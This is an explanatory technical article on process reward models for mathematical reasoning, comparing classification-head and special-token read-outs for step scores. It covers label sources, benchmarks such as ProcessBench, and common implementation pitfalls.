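# Classification heads versus special-token prediction for scoring reasoning steps

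## What does it mean to score a reasoning step with a language model?

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that scores each step of a worked solution, usually another language model's solution to a mathematics problem. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate solutions, or as the reward when they train the solution-writing model by reinforcement learning. A PRM starts as a pretrained language model, called its backbone, which outputs probabilities for the next token, a short piece of text, and has no output that means "this step is correct". The developer therefore has to choose a read-out, a rule that turns the backbone's internal state into a step score. The two common read-outs are a new classification head and the predicted probability of a special token.

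A small example helps to fix ideas. A group buys five tickets at 12 dollars each and gets 10 dollars off the total. A language model writes:

- Step 1: 5 × 12 = 60.
- Step 2: 60 − 10 = 40.
- Step 3: The group pays 40 dollars.

Step 1 is right, but step 2 is wrong because 60 − 10 is 50. Step 3 is harder to classify because it follows from step 2 but is false.

### From text to hidden state to probability

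A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single symbols. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how the now standard design, the decoder-only transformer, processes them. The model replaces each token with a vector of numbers. A stack of 12 to 96 or more identical blocks then updates the vector at every position. Within a block, an operation called attention brings in information from other positions, while the rest of the block works on each position separately. After the last block, a final normalisation rescales the vector to give the hidden state at that position, written h below. The length of h is fixed for a given model (512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer), however long the preceding text is.

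To predict the next token, the model multiplies the hidden state by its unembedding matrix, which holds one vector u for every token in the vocabulary. Each product is a single number, the logit of that token:

logit of token v = u_v · h

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole set of logits into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

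probability of token v = exp(logit of v) / sum over all tokens w of exp(logit of w)

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For a yes-or-no question with a single logit, the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−logit)) converts the logit to a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes about 0.88.

Jurafsky and Martin use "head" for any extra circuitry on top of the transformer that fits it to a task, so they call the unembedding matrix and softmax together the "language modeling head". In that sense every PRM has a head. The narrower term "classification head" means a new layer that the pretrained model did not have.

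### Why one pass scores every step

In a decoder model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. A mask sets the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a weight of exactly zero. The hidden state at the end of step 2 therefore depends only on the problem, step 1 and step 2, and changing or deleting step 3 would not affect it.

The model also computes all positions in parallel, so a single run over the ticket solution yields a hidden state, and therefore a score, at the end of each of the three steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) score all the steps of a solution with one such forward pass in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the OpenAI paper behind much of the later work on PRMs.

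Strictly speaking, the model scores the solution so far. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats the score as a property of the prefix, meaning the problem and all the steps up to the current one. This suits search, where the PRM has to rate a partial solution before the rest of it exists. However, it also means that a later step can never help show that an earlier one was wrong.

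The architecture guarantees only that the hidden state can depend on every earlier token. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the stronger assumption that the hidden state encodes all the information in the prefix. Whether this fixed-length vector contains what a read-out needs to detect the error in 60 − 10 = 40 depends on what the backbone has learned in pretraining and afterwards.

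### Steps, outcomes and processes

Formatting largely determines what counts as a step. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. Other developers split solutions at double line breaks, which language models use very unevenly. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected solutions from twelve models and found that some had breaks in the middle of a thought, while others packed several deductions into one paragraph. The team removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones.

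An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct, which a program can usually check, whereas a PRM has a training target for each step. The two models can otherwise be nearly the same. During training, the ORM of Lightman and colleagues makes a prediction at every token, with the same target throughout the solution, and the prediction at the last token serves as the score. For the ticket solution, the ORM's target is 0 at every token because 40 dollars is the wrong answer. The PRM's targets are 1 for step 1 and 0 for step 2, so they show where the solution went wrong, which the ORM has to infer.

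Training usually minimises the cross-entropy between the target y and the score r:

loss = −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r)

The loss for step 2 is about 2.3 if the PRM gives it a score of 0.9, and about 0.1 if the score is 0.1. The formula works with both hard labels, where y is 0 or 1, and soft labels, where y is between 0 and 1.

### Where the step labels come from

Two datasets recur in the literature, and their labels do not mean the same thing.

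Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K by paying people to label the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems. The training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Each label is positive, neutral or negative. Under the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and any other step is negative. (The body of the same paper describes neutral more loosely, as a label for ambiguous cases such as a subtly misleading step.) In the phase that produced most of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so step 3 of the ticket solution would have no label. The team mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer and a high score from the current PRM, and only about 14% of the solutions in the dataset reach the correct final answer.

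*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels reasoning steps without human labellers. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this potential, the method has a language model write eight continuations from the end of each step and a program check their final answers. The hard label is 1 if any of the eight reaches the correct answer, and the soft label is the fraction that do. The method produced labels for about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset) and 270,000 to competition problems (MATH).

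Suppose that seven of the eight continuations from step 1 of the ticket solution reach 50 dollars. Step 1 then has a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.875, which is reasonable. Suppose also that step 2 contains an error, and one of its eight continuations corrects it. Step 2 then has a soft label of 0.125 but a hard label of 1, even though it is wrong. Conversely, a correct step can be scored too low if the model generating the continuations cannot solve the next part of the problem. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore object in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that sampled continuations measure the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, whereas a PRM is supposed to measure whether the step itself is correct.

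### Two ways to test a PRM

In a best-of-N test, a language model writes N solutions to each problem, the PRM picks the one with the highest score, and a program checks its final answer. The step scores must therefore be combined into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest. If the ticket solution has step scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.20, the product is 0.019 and the minimum is 0.10. With either method, one low step score is enough to give the whole solution a low score. The choice of method made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' experiments. When the PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, 78.2% of the chosen answers were correct with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

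Best-of-N doesn't detect faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer, which is common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions with correct final answers, and the experts found errors in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems. A PRM that correctly gives such a flawed solution a low score doesn't improve its best-of-N result by doing so, and may worsen it.

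ProcessBench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, directly tests how well a process reward model (PRM) judges individual steps. It has 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest error or found none. The PRM must identify that exact step or, where the experts found none, classify the whole solution as error-free. The main metric, ProcessBench F1, is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on those without.

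F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A PRM that accepts every step passes all the sound solutions (b = 100%) but locates none of the errors (a = 0), so its F1 is 0. Zheng and colleagues trained a more typical PRM on PRM800K. On the MATH problems, it located 48.0% of the errors and passed 90.1% of the sound solutions, for an F1 of 62.6.

F1 does not measure performance on steps after the first error. Zheng and colleagues chose this deliberately, because it is unclear whether steps like "the group pays 40 dollars" count as correct. PRMBench, a benchmark that *GPRM* (2026) uses alongside ProcessBench, covers all the erroneous steps in a solution.

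F1 also depends on a threshold, because each score must first be converted into a verdict. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step with a score below 0.5 as the error. With scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20 on the ticket solution, that rule would wrongly pick step 3, while a threshold of 0.7 would correctly pick step 2. For PRMs that output scalar scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part of the benchmark, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) did the same with the MATH part. Both papers used the verdicts of binary classifiers directly. Some published F1 scores therefore depend on a threshold fitted to part of the benchmark and others do not, which makes it harder to compare read-outs across papers.

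Best-of-8 accuracy and F1 on ProcessBench can rank the same PRMs in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from one 7-billion-parameter backbone on different labels. Best-of-8 accuracy is averaged over seven sets of problems, and F1 over the four parts of ProcessBench.

| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
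| Verdicts of a large language model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The top two rows differ only in their labels, while PRM800K also has different problems and solutions. The best-of-8 scores span a single point, too little to conclude much from, and a simple majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2. The F1 scores span more than 16 points, even though the backbone is the same. A difference of that size between two published PRMs may therefore be unrelated to their read-outs.

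### The two read-outs, and two kinds of special token

A classification head is a small new layer that maps the hidden state at the end of a step to one number or a few class scores. Label-token prediction keeps the language model's unembedding matrix and uses the probability of a designated vocabulary token, such as "+" rather than "-", as the step score.

The phrase "special token" can refer to either of two things. A step marker is a token in the input, placed at the end of a step to show where to read the score. A label token is a possible output whose probability represents a verdict on the step. The PRM of Li and colleagues has both. They insert the same marker after every step, so the marker after the correct step 5 × 12 = 60 would be identical to the one after the incorrect step 60 − 10 = 40 and carries no verdict. At each marker, they take the logits of "Yes" and "No" and apply softmax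 to those two alone. "Yes" and "No" are the label tokens, and neither has to appear in the solution.

The presence of a marker in the input does not show which read-out a PRM uses. Li and colleagues also attach a small linear head at the same marker to estimate how reliable the score is. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained has a classification head and no label tokens, and it uses the existing line breaks between steps as markers.

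## How does a classification head produce a step score?

To build a PRM with a classification head, a developer removes the backbone's unembedding matrix, or leaves it in place and ignores its output, and attaches a new layer to the hidden state. The simplest such layer has one weight for each number in the hidden state, plus a bias, and computes a single logit:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the end of the step, w is the weight vector and b is the bias. The sigmoid function then turns s into a score r between 0 and 1. A token's logit comes from almost the same formula, but the backbone already has its token vectors from pretraining, whereas the developer has to train w on step labels.

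Suppose that the hidden state has three numbers instead of several thousand, and that training has so far arrived at w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −0.2. With made-up hidden states, the ticket solution gives these results:

| Step | h | s | Score r | Target y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 12 = 60 | (1.0, −0.5, 0.6) | 2.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 60 − 10 = 40 | (−0.5, 1.2, 0.2) | −2.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |
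| The group pays 40 dollars | (−0.3, 0.8, 0.2) | −1.4 | 0.20 | none | none |

For step 2, the sum is 2 × (−0.5) − 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = −2.2, and the sigmoid of −2.2 is 0.10. Step 3 also gets a score, but it adds nothing to the loss because PRM800K-style labels stop at the first error.

With cross-entropy and a sigmoid, the slope of the loss with respect to s is r − y, the score minus the target. That is −0.05 for step 1 and 0.10 for step 2, so the next update raises the first logit a little and pushes the second down about twice as hard. The update changes w and b, and also the backbone's weights unless the developer has frozen them. If the backbone is trainable, the loss at the end of step 2 also changes how the model processes "60 − 10" and the problem.

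The head computes a logit at every token, so the training code has to leave tokens in the middle of a step out of the loss. By convention, a label of −100 marks a position to skip. Hugging Face uses this convention in *PRM Trainer*, an experimental part of TRL, its open-source library for training language models after pretraining. The example script loads the backbone as a token classifier, the type of model that might label each word in a sentence as a person, a place or neither. In one of the trainer's tests, a 15-token input contains a question and two steps, each ending with a two-token separator. Only the second token of each separator has a real label, which is 1 for the first step and 0 for the second. The other 13 labels are −100.

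### One output, two or three

A head can also have one output per class, with softmax to turn the logits into probabilities. For two classes, this is the same as applying a sigmoid to the difference between the logits:

probability of "correct" = sigmoid(logit of "correct" − logit of "incorrect")

A second output therefore doesn't expand what the head can express. It is mainly useful with software that expects one output for each class.

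The classification head of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used open PRM, has two outputs. Qwen's example code applies softmax to the two logits at the end of each step and keeps the probability of the positive class as the step's score. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the model on Alibaba's Qwen team, call this a "scalar-value head", although that name suggests a single output. The code scores a four-step solution to a word problem about plastic flamingos. Step 2 counts 18 pink flamingos where there are only 12, which makes the final answer wrong. The four scores are 1.00, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.00.

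Qwen also reports scores of 0.99, 0.23, 0.68 and 0.94 for the same solution from a PRM trained only on PRM800K. The two models have the same backbone and read-out, and both score step 2 lowest, but they differ by 0.30 on step 3, which builds on the error. Like PRM800K, the data for Zhang and colleagues' first PRMs had no labels after the first error. A head trained on such data has no direct target for those later steps, so its scores for them are extrapolations.

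A third class does add something. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, replace the next-token layer with one linear layer over the three PRM800K labels: positive, neutral and negative. Their evaluator, ReasonEval, derives two scores from the three probabilities:

validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral)

If step 1 of the ticket solution had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, its validity would be 0.91 and its redundancy 0.24. Xia and colleagues score a whole solution by the lowest validity and the highest redundancy of any step, so one wrong step makes the solution invalid and one pointless step makes it redundant.

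The PRM that Qwen trained on PRM800K can't make this distinction, because the team merged the positive and neutral labels into one class. How much the PRM loses is unclear, since redundancy is hard to detect even with its own class. When Xia and colleagues trained ReasonEval from seven backbones, the area under the curve (AUC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) for individual steps was 80 to 93 for errors but only 67 to 72 for redundancy.

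Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also uses three classes. He writes that developers traditionally train PRMs with a language modelling head that outputs a token at the end of each step. But his sample code adds a new linear layer with three outputs and never uses the unembedding matrix, so it is a classification head in the sense used here. His summary table also describes the PRM's output layer as a per-token head that predicts step correctness. The code is the better guide to which read-out a PRM has.

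### One layer or two

Heads vary widely in size. Lambert quotes the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, whose verifier was an early ORM with a two-parameter head. The verifier kept the unembedding layer and applied one gain and one bias to its logits, which puts it between a standard classification head and special-token prediction.

A linear head needs one weight for each number in the hidden state. ZaandaTeika, in *Qwen2.5-7B-SHARP-Step*, a recent PRM with the same backbone as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, lists a hidden state of 3,584 numbers, so a linear head with one output would have 3,585 parameters including the bias. Both of these PRMs have a much larger head. Zhang and colleagues mention only "two linear layers", but the code in vLLM, a program for running language models, shows the full design:

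1. A linear layer maps the hidden state to a vector of the same length.
2. A function called ReLU replaces every negative number in that vector with zero.
3. A second linear layer maps the result to two class logits.

The first layer alone has about 12.8 million weights, though that is still less than 0.2% of the whole model.

Without the ReLU, the head's two linear layers could compute only what a single linear layer can, because multiplying a vector by one matrix and then another is the same as multiplying it once by their product. With the ReLU, the head can separate correct from incorrect steps with a bent boundary, whereas a linear head can only use a flat one. A PRM may not need a bent boundary, because if training also updates the backbone, the backbone can learn to produce hidden states that a flat boundary separates well.

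Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this choice directly in *You Only Judge Once*, but their model compares whole responses to questions about images and videos rather than scoring reasoning steps. They trained a 4-billion-parameter backbone on 73,000 examples with each of six heads. One head was linear, and the other five had a hidden layer, each with a different activation function (Qwen's head uses ReLU).

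| Head | Average accuracy on six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Two layers, SiLU | 64.8 |
| Linear | 64.0 |
| Two layers, ReLU | 64.0 |
| Two layers, GeLU | 63.8 |
| Two layers, SeLU | 63.2 |
| Two layers, Tanh | 60.5 |

The best two-layer head beat the linear head by 0.8 points, while the ReLU version only matched the linear head. The worst activation function lowered the score by 3.5 points. Yang and colleagues chose SiLU and note that BaseReward, another multimodal reward model, also worked best with a two-layer SiLU head. This is weak evidence for PRMs, because Yang and colleagues trained their heads to rank competing responses to one question, while a PRM has to judge each step on its own. Still, nothing in the results suggests that Qwen's extra 12.8 million weights make a large difference.

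Yang and colleagues draw the new layer's initial weights at random from a normal distribution centred on zero and set its biases to zero. If a linear head starts with a zero bias and weights close to zero, every s is close to 0 and every step, right or wrong, scores about 0.5. The cross-entropy loss therefore starts at about 0.69 per step.

### Where to read the score

The simplest approach is to read the score at the step's last token. Xia and colleagues do this in both training and testing, reasoning that this token contains the full information about the step. Yang and colleagues compared the last token with other ways of representing a response. The last token alone gave 64.8%, averaging the hidden states of all tokens gave 64.6%, and combinations of the first and last tokens gave between 62.7% and 63.4%.

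The last token of a step might be a digit, a full stop or a closing bracket, so many developers insert a step marker so that the head always reads at the same token. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B uses a special token named extra_0. Qwen recommends splitting the solution at double line breaks, and the example code then replaces each break with extra_0 and adds one more at the end. The ticket solution would have three markers. Zhang and colleagues write that they compute the loss on the last token of each step, which is consistent with this procedure if the marker counts as part of the step.

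Markers differ even among closely related models. Qwen's instructions for the PRM trained on PRM800K also use extra_0, although Zheng and colleagues describe the same PRM as using the line breaks between steps. PURE's *Qwen2.5 Math 7B PRM800K*, another PRM trained on those labels, uses a newline token after each step. Hugging Face's trainer also uses a newline by default, but developers can choose another separator.

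The marker's position also determines what information the score can reflect. Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *ToolComp*, tested this on tasks in which a language model calls tools such as a web search or a calculator. Each step has a thought, an action, a tool input and usually an observation (the tool's output). They put a linear head on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, inserted special tokens for it to read, and averaged the cross-entropy loss over those tokens. They tried four placements of the tokens. For each, the PRM chose one of 30 attempts at every task, and the table shows how often the chosen attempt had the right final answer.

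| Where the markers go | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One per step, after the observation | 60.25 |
| One per step, before the observation | 55.43 |
| One after each part, including the observation | 49.48 |
| One after each part, excluding the observation | 45.70 |

A score read before the observation cannot reflect the tool's output. Moving the marker to after the observation added about 5 points with one marker per step and about 4 points with several markers per step.

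Using one marker per step instead of several made a larger difference, around 10 points, but this comparison doesn't isolate the marker's position. With several markers, the PRM also trains on a separate label for each part of the step and produces more scores per attempt. Nath and colleagues suggest that the finer labels may be noisy. How they combined the scores could also matter. In their best setup, they ranked each attempt by its highest step score, and accuracy fell to 23.68% when they used the lowest instead. If they ranked the other setups the same way, every extra marker gave a bad attempt another chance of a high score.

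### What can go wrong

Most mistakes with a classification head produce no error message. The head turns any hidden state into a number between 0 and 1, so a score from the wrong position looks like a valid one. vLLM partly guards against this by selecting the step positions by default in its class for Qwen's PRM. Its class for the related whole-response reward model instead returns an output for every token.

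Separators made of ordinary text are the most likely to cause scoring errors. In Hugging Face's test, the separator's first token has no label, so a program that reads the score there gets an output that was never trained. Tokenisation can also create a mismatch between training and testing. The TRL training code that Lambert reproduces appends the separator to each step as a separate sequence of tokens, whereas Hugging Face's documentation example for testing a trained PRM joins the steps and separators into one string before tokenising it. Some tokenisers merge a full stop and the line break after it into a single token, in which case the head reads from a token that never carried a label in training. Yang and colleagues avoid this by registering their separator as a special token, so that it always maps to the same single token.

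However, a newly added special token has no usefully trained embedding, the input vector that the backbone needs for every token. The hidden state at the marker depends partly on this vector. Training can correct for a poor starting point, but if the developer freezes the embeddings, the rest of the model has to adapt to an arbitrary vector. If the developer trains the new embedding but forgets to save it, the scores change when someone loads the model. A newline already has a well-trained embedding. Yang and colleagues use their special token only to find where each response ends, and they read the hidden state at the token just before that special token.

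The rest of the input has to match the training format as well. ZaandaTeika's PRM has the same backbone, marker and head design as Qwen's, but its input should be plain text with the headings "Question" and "Solution". Qwen's example code wraps the problem and solution in a chat format with a system message. If a user swaps the two formats, the code will still find every marker and score each one, but the hidden states will come from a kind of input the head was not trained on.

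Hugging Face's trainer cuts the problem and solution to a combined 1,024 tokens by default, so long solutions can lose their last steps and the labels for them. Nath and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens for their tool-use tasks.

The order of the classes can also cause errors, because a head's outputs are identified only by number. In Qwen's PRMs and Hugging Face's example, output 1 (counting from 0) means "correct". In Lambert's three-class code, output 1 means "neutral" and output 2 means "correct". Using Qwen's scoring rule with Lambert's head would therefore rank steps by the predicted probability that they are neutral.

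The last common failure involves LoRA, which freezes the backbone's original weights and trains small additional matrices, called an adapter. Developers often save and share only the adapter. The classification head is a new layer outside the adapter, so it may not be saved. According to the TRL guide in Mintlify's *reward trainer*, developers who use LoRA to train a reward model from an ordinary language model must list the head, named "score", among the modules to save. The software then trains the head and stores it with the adapter. Without the trained head, the model may load with a random one, which would make the scores meaningless even though the adapter is intact.

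## How does predicting a special token produce a step score?

Label-token prediction scores steps with the backbone's own unembedding matrix instead of a new layer. The developer picks two or three vocabulary tokens to represent verdicts and trains the model to predict the right one at the end of each step. If these tokens are already in the vocabulary, there is no separate head to lose when saving or sharing the model.

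### Training on one token per step

With "+" and "-" as the label tokens, and labels that stop at the first error, a developer would prepare the ticket solution like this:

1. Put a step marker after each step.
2. Set the training target to "+" at the marker after 5 × 12 = 60, and to "-" at the marker after 60 − 10 = 40.
3. Mask all other positions, including the marker after step 3, so that they add nothing to the loss.
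4. Train with the ordinary next-token loss, which is −log of the target token's probability under the full-vocabulary softmax.

In ordinary language modelling, the target at each position is the next token in the text. Here the developer replaces the target at each marker with a verdict. For example, the target at the first marker is "+", although the text continues with step 2. The verdicts appear only as targets, so the model never reads them as input.

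Masking keeps the model from also training on the text of the solution. Without it, the model would be trained to predict false equations like 60 − 10 = 40, and the two verdicts would contribute little to the loss compared with dozens of ordinary tokens.

### Two probabilities from the same logits

At test time, PRMs usually score each step directly from the probabilities of the verdict tokens rather than generating a verdict, because a generated "+" looks the same whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99. A single forward pass gives the logits at every marker.

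Suppose that at the marker after step 1, the logit is 3.2 for "+" and 1.1 for "-". Exponentiating them gives 24.53 and 3.00. Suppose also that all the other tokens in the vocabulary together add 10 to the softmax sum. The developer can then report either of two scores:

two-token softmax: 24.53 / (24.53 + 3.00) = 0.891

full-vocabulary softmax: 24.53 / (24.53 + 3.00 + 10) = 0.654

The full-vocabulary score is the probability that the model produces "+" next. The two-token score is the probability of "+" given that the next token is one of the two labels.

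Developers need to state which of these scores they report, because the choice can change the result. If the other tokens contributed 40 to the denominator instead of 10, the full-vocabulary score would drop to 0.363 and a threshold of 0.5 would mark the step as wrong, while the two-token score would still be 0.891. The gap also grows when step scores are multiplied. With the original value of 10, the product of ten such steps is about 0.31 with the two-token softmax and 0.014 with the full vocabulary.

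The two-token score has its own weakness, because it looks normal even when the model is not about to give a verdict. If the input had the wrong format and the other tokens contributed 10,000 to the softmax denominator, the full-vocabulary score would be 0.002, but the two-token score would not change. A simple check is to add up the full-vocabulary probabilities of the label tokens. In the original example they sum to 0.734, which is low for a trained PRM.

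Training normally closes this gap between the two scores. The next-token loss for step 1 is −log 0.654, or about 0.43, of which 0.12 comes from the choice between "+" and "-" and 0.31 from the probability that went to other tokens. As the model learns to predict only "+" or "-" at a marker, the second part shrinks towards zero.

### From "correct" and "incorrect" to "+" and "-"

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to predict a "correct" or "incorrect" token after each step. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution. Every step before it got the label "correct", and the mistake and all later steps got "incorrect". For the ticket solution, the three targets would be "correct", "incorrect" and "incorrect", so step 3 has a target, unlike in PRM800K.

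Their ORM used the same two tokens, and the target token after every step showed whether the final answer was correct. The team initialized the PRM from the trained ORM because they had only 1,560 annotated solutions.

To choose among 96 solutions to a problem, Uesato and colleagues added up the estimated probabilities of all the solutions with the same final answer and took the answer with the largest total. The absolute size of the scores matters here, because two solutions that share an answer and score 0.4 each would beat a single solution that scores 0.7. Switching from one softmax to the other could therefore change which answer wins, even if it left the ranking of individual solutions unchanged.

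Lightman and colleagues kept the single predicted token but trained their PRM to label each step positive, neutral or negative. The model predicts the label after the step's last token, and training maximises the log-likelihood of the correct labels. This works in a standard language-model training pipeline, although they found that low learning rates were important for stability. They count neutral as positive, so a step's score is the probability of the positive label plus that of the neutral label. When they multiplied the step scores to score a solution, counting neutral as negative instead lowered best-of-1,860 accuracy by only 0.8 points.

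In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues went back to two labels after finding little difference between two classes and three. They used one special token for "has potential" and another for "no potential", and trained on hard labels, which fit the standard pipeline. The code on Math-Shepherd's model card shows that the label tokens are the ordinary symbols "+" and "-", not new vocabulary items. The step marker is "ки", a pair of Cyrillic letters unlikely to appear in an English solution to a maths problem.

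The code on the card finds each "ки" in the input, takes the logits of "+" and "-" at that position, and applies a two-token softmax. The example is a word problem about selling eggs, with two versions of a four-step solution. The correct version ends with 9 × 2 = 18, and its steps score 0.9955, 0.9958, 0.9983 and 0.9957. In the other version, the last step has 17 instead of 18, and its score falls to 0.0240. The first three scores are identical in both versions, as expected for a model in which later tokens cannot affect earlier scores.

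OpenR, an open-source project for training reasoning models, computes step scores in almost the same way. Its marker is five consecutive line breaks. According to OpenR's *Supervised Training for PRMs*, the model predicts the token after the marker, and the score is the probability of "+" in a softmax over "+" and "-". The training data combines PRM800K, Math-Shepherd and OpenR's own dataset.

The same symbol can have different meanings. In Math-Shepherd, "-" means that none of the sampled continuations reached the right answer. In OpenR's sample data, four steps labelled "+" follow a step labelled "-". This could not happen under Uesato and colleagues' rule, which labels everything after the first mistake "incorrect". Two PRMs can therefore use the same label tokens, read by the same code, and still produce scores that mean different things.

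### Verdicts as chat turns

Many developers start from a model already trained for conversation. The open-source project RLHFlow, for example, trained a PRM from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. RLHFlow uses next-token prediction for both its PRM and its ORM. When used to select from 1,024 Mistral-7B solutions to each MATH problem, the PRM reached 46.3% and the ORM 43.6%. RLHFlow calls its method a "generative PRM", although a PRM of this type can score a step without generating text.

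With a chat model, the developer can present scoring as a conversation. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) begin with a system message that tells the model to judge one step at a time and reply only with "+" or "-". The first user turn contains the problem and step 1, and each later user turn contains the next step. The assistant replies after each turn. *VisualPRM* (2025) uses the same format for problems with images and puts the image in the first turn.

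In this format, the verdict is the actual next token in the text, so the developer does not have to override any targets. However, the code must read the score one position before the verdict, because a language model's output at each position predicts the following token.

The DreamPRM model card on Hugging Face shows how fragile this method can be. The user turn contains the question and the reasoning so far, and the assistant turn always contains "+", even if the step is wrong. This "+" is a placeholder that cannot affect its own score, because the model makes its prediction before reading it. The code applies a two-token softmax to the logits at a fixed position, the fourth token from the end.

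The code reads the fourth position from the end because that position predicts the verdict. In the chat format that Gadetsky and colleagues use, an assistant turn ends with the verdict, an end-of-turn token and a line break, so the verdict is the third token from the end. A chat template without the closing line break would shift everything by one, and the code would read the wrong position without raising an error. Searching for the verdict's position is safer than counting from the end.

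### Choosing the label tokens

Developers have three sorts of token to choose from: meaningful words, symbols, and reserved tokens that some vocabularies include for later use.

The backbone was trained on text in which people use words such as "correct" or "Yes" to judge statements, so the logits for these words may carry some information about a step before any PRM training. The meanings of "+" and "-" depend more on context. For example, a "+" after 5 × 12 = 60 could continue the sum. A marker or a new chat turn separates the verdict from the equation, and an instruction can define the symbols. Gadetsky and colleagues need such an instruction because they take scores from a model that was not trained on step labels.

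A reserved token has no competing meaning and is always a single token. But its vector in the unembedding matrix has had no useful training, so the PRM has to learn it from the step labels, much as it would learn the weights of a new classification head.

There is little published evidence on whether the choice of tokens matters. With hundreds of thousands of step labels, a model can probably learn to use almost any pair, so the choice is more likely to matter with few labels or none. The meaning of the labels has a clearer effect. *VisualPRM* compares two labels, "+" and "-", defined as in Math-Shepherd, with a set of three, "+", "=" and "-", which show whether the step raised, did not change or lowered the share of sampled continuations that reach the right answer.

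In the three-label version, the step score is a sum of the label probabilities weighted by 1, 0 and −1, so probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give a score of 0.58. When the PRM picked one of eight solutions by InternVL2.5-8B, accuracy across seven benchmarks was 41.1% with two labels and 37.4% with three. The paper attributes the gap to noise, since a small change in the share of successful continuations is hard to estimate from 16 samples. The experiment changes both the number of labels and their definitions, so it is not evidence against a third token itself.

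### Labels that are not the token they seem to be

A tokeniser often has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space. Each has its own vector and logit. If training used the version with the space and the scoring code looks up the version without it, the score comes from a token that was never used as a label.

The code on Math-Shepherd's model card gets its two label tokens by tokenising the string "+ -" and dropping the initial start-of-text token. Because the minus sign follows a space in that string, a developer who tokenises "-" alone may get a different token. Moving the code to another backbone may also change the token. The reliable method is to tokenise a complete training example and check which token appears in the verdict's position.

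Another solution is to accept several forms of each label. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which has language models judge whether statements are true or false, reads the verdict from two sets of five tokens. The set for "true" includes versions with and without a leading space and with different capitalisation. A PRM could also use a set of tokens for each label and add up the probabilities within each set, which would count any probability the model had spread over the variants.

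Labels that split into several tokens cause worse errors. If a tokeniser splits "incorrect" into "in" and "correct" but keeps "correct" whole, code that takes the last token of each label would use "correct" for both verdicts and score every step exactly 0.5. Code that takes the first token would compare "correct" with "in", which also starts many unrelated words. The DreamPRM code takes the last token, which skips any start-of-text token and is harmless for "+" and "-" as long as each is one token. However, the code would give no warning if someone changed the labels to longer words.

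A two-token label can be scored properly by multiplying the probability of "in" by the probability of "correct" after "in". However, the second probability requires "in" to be in the input, so the model can no longer score every step from one ordinary pass. Using only single-token labels is easier. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* drops any form that its tokeniser splits. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, sorts documents by topic by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and checks that each is a single token when loading the model.

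### Earlier verdicts in the context

If verdicts appear only as training targets, the verdict on one step cannot affect how the model judges later steps. In the chat format, the model reads each verdict as part of its input before it judges the next step.

Multi-turn training normally leaves the true labels in the earlier turns. For the ticket solution, the model's input would include the "-" after step 2 when it predicts the verdict on "The group pays 40 dollars". If the dataset labels every step after a mistake as wrong, the model can label step 3 correctly by copying the last verdict instead of checking the step. Gadetsky and colleagues' system message explicitly requires the model to answer "-" for the rest of the problem after one incorrect step.

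The true labels are not available at test time, so something else has to fill those turns, such as the model's own verdicts. But the model then has to score the steps one by one, and a wrong verdict on step 1 can influence all the later ones. DreamPRM's format avoids earlier verdicts by putting the whole partial solution into one user turn, but it needs a separate input for each step.

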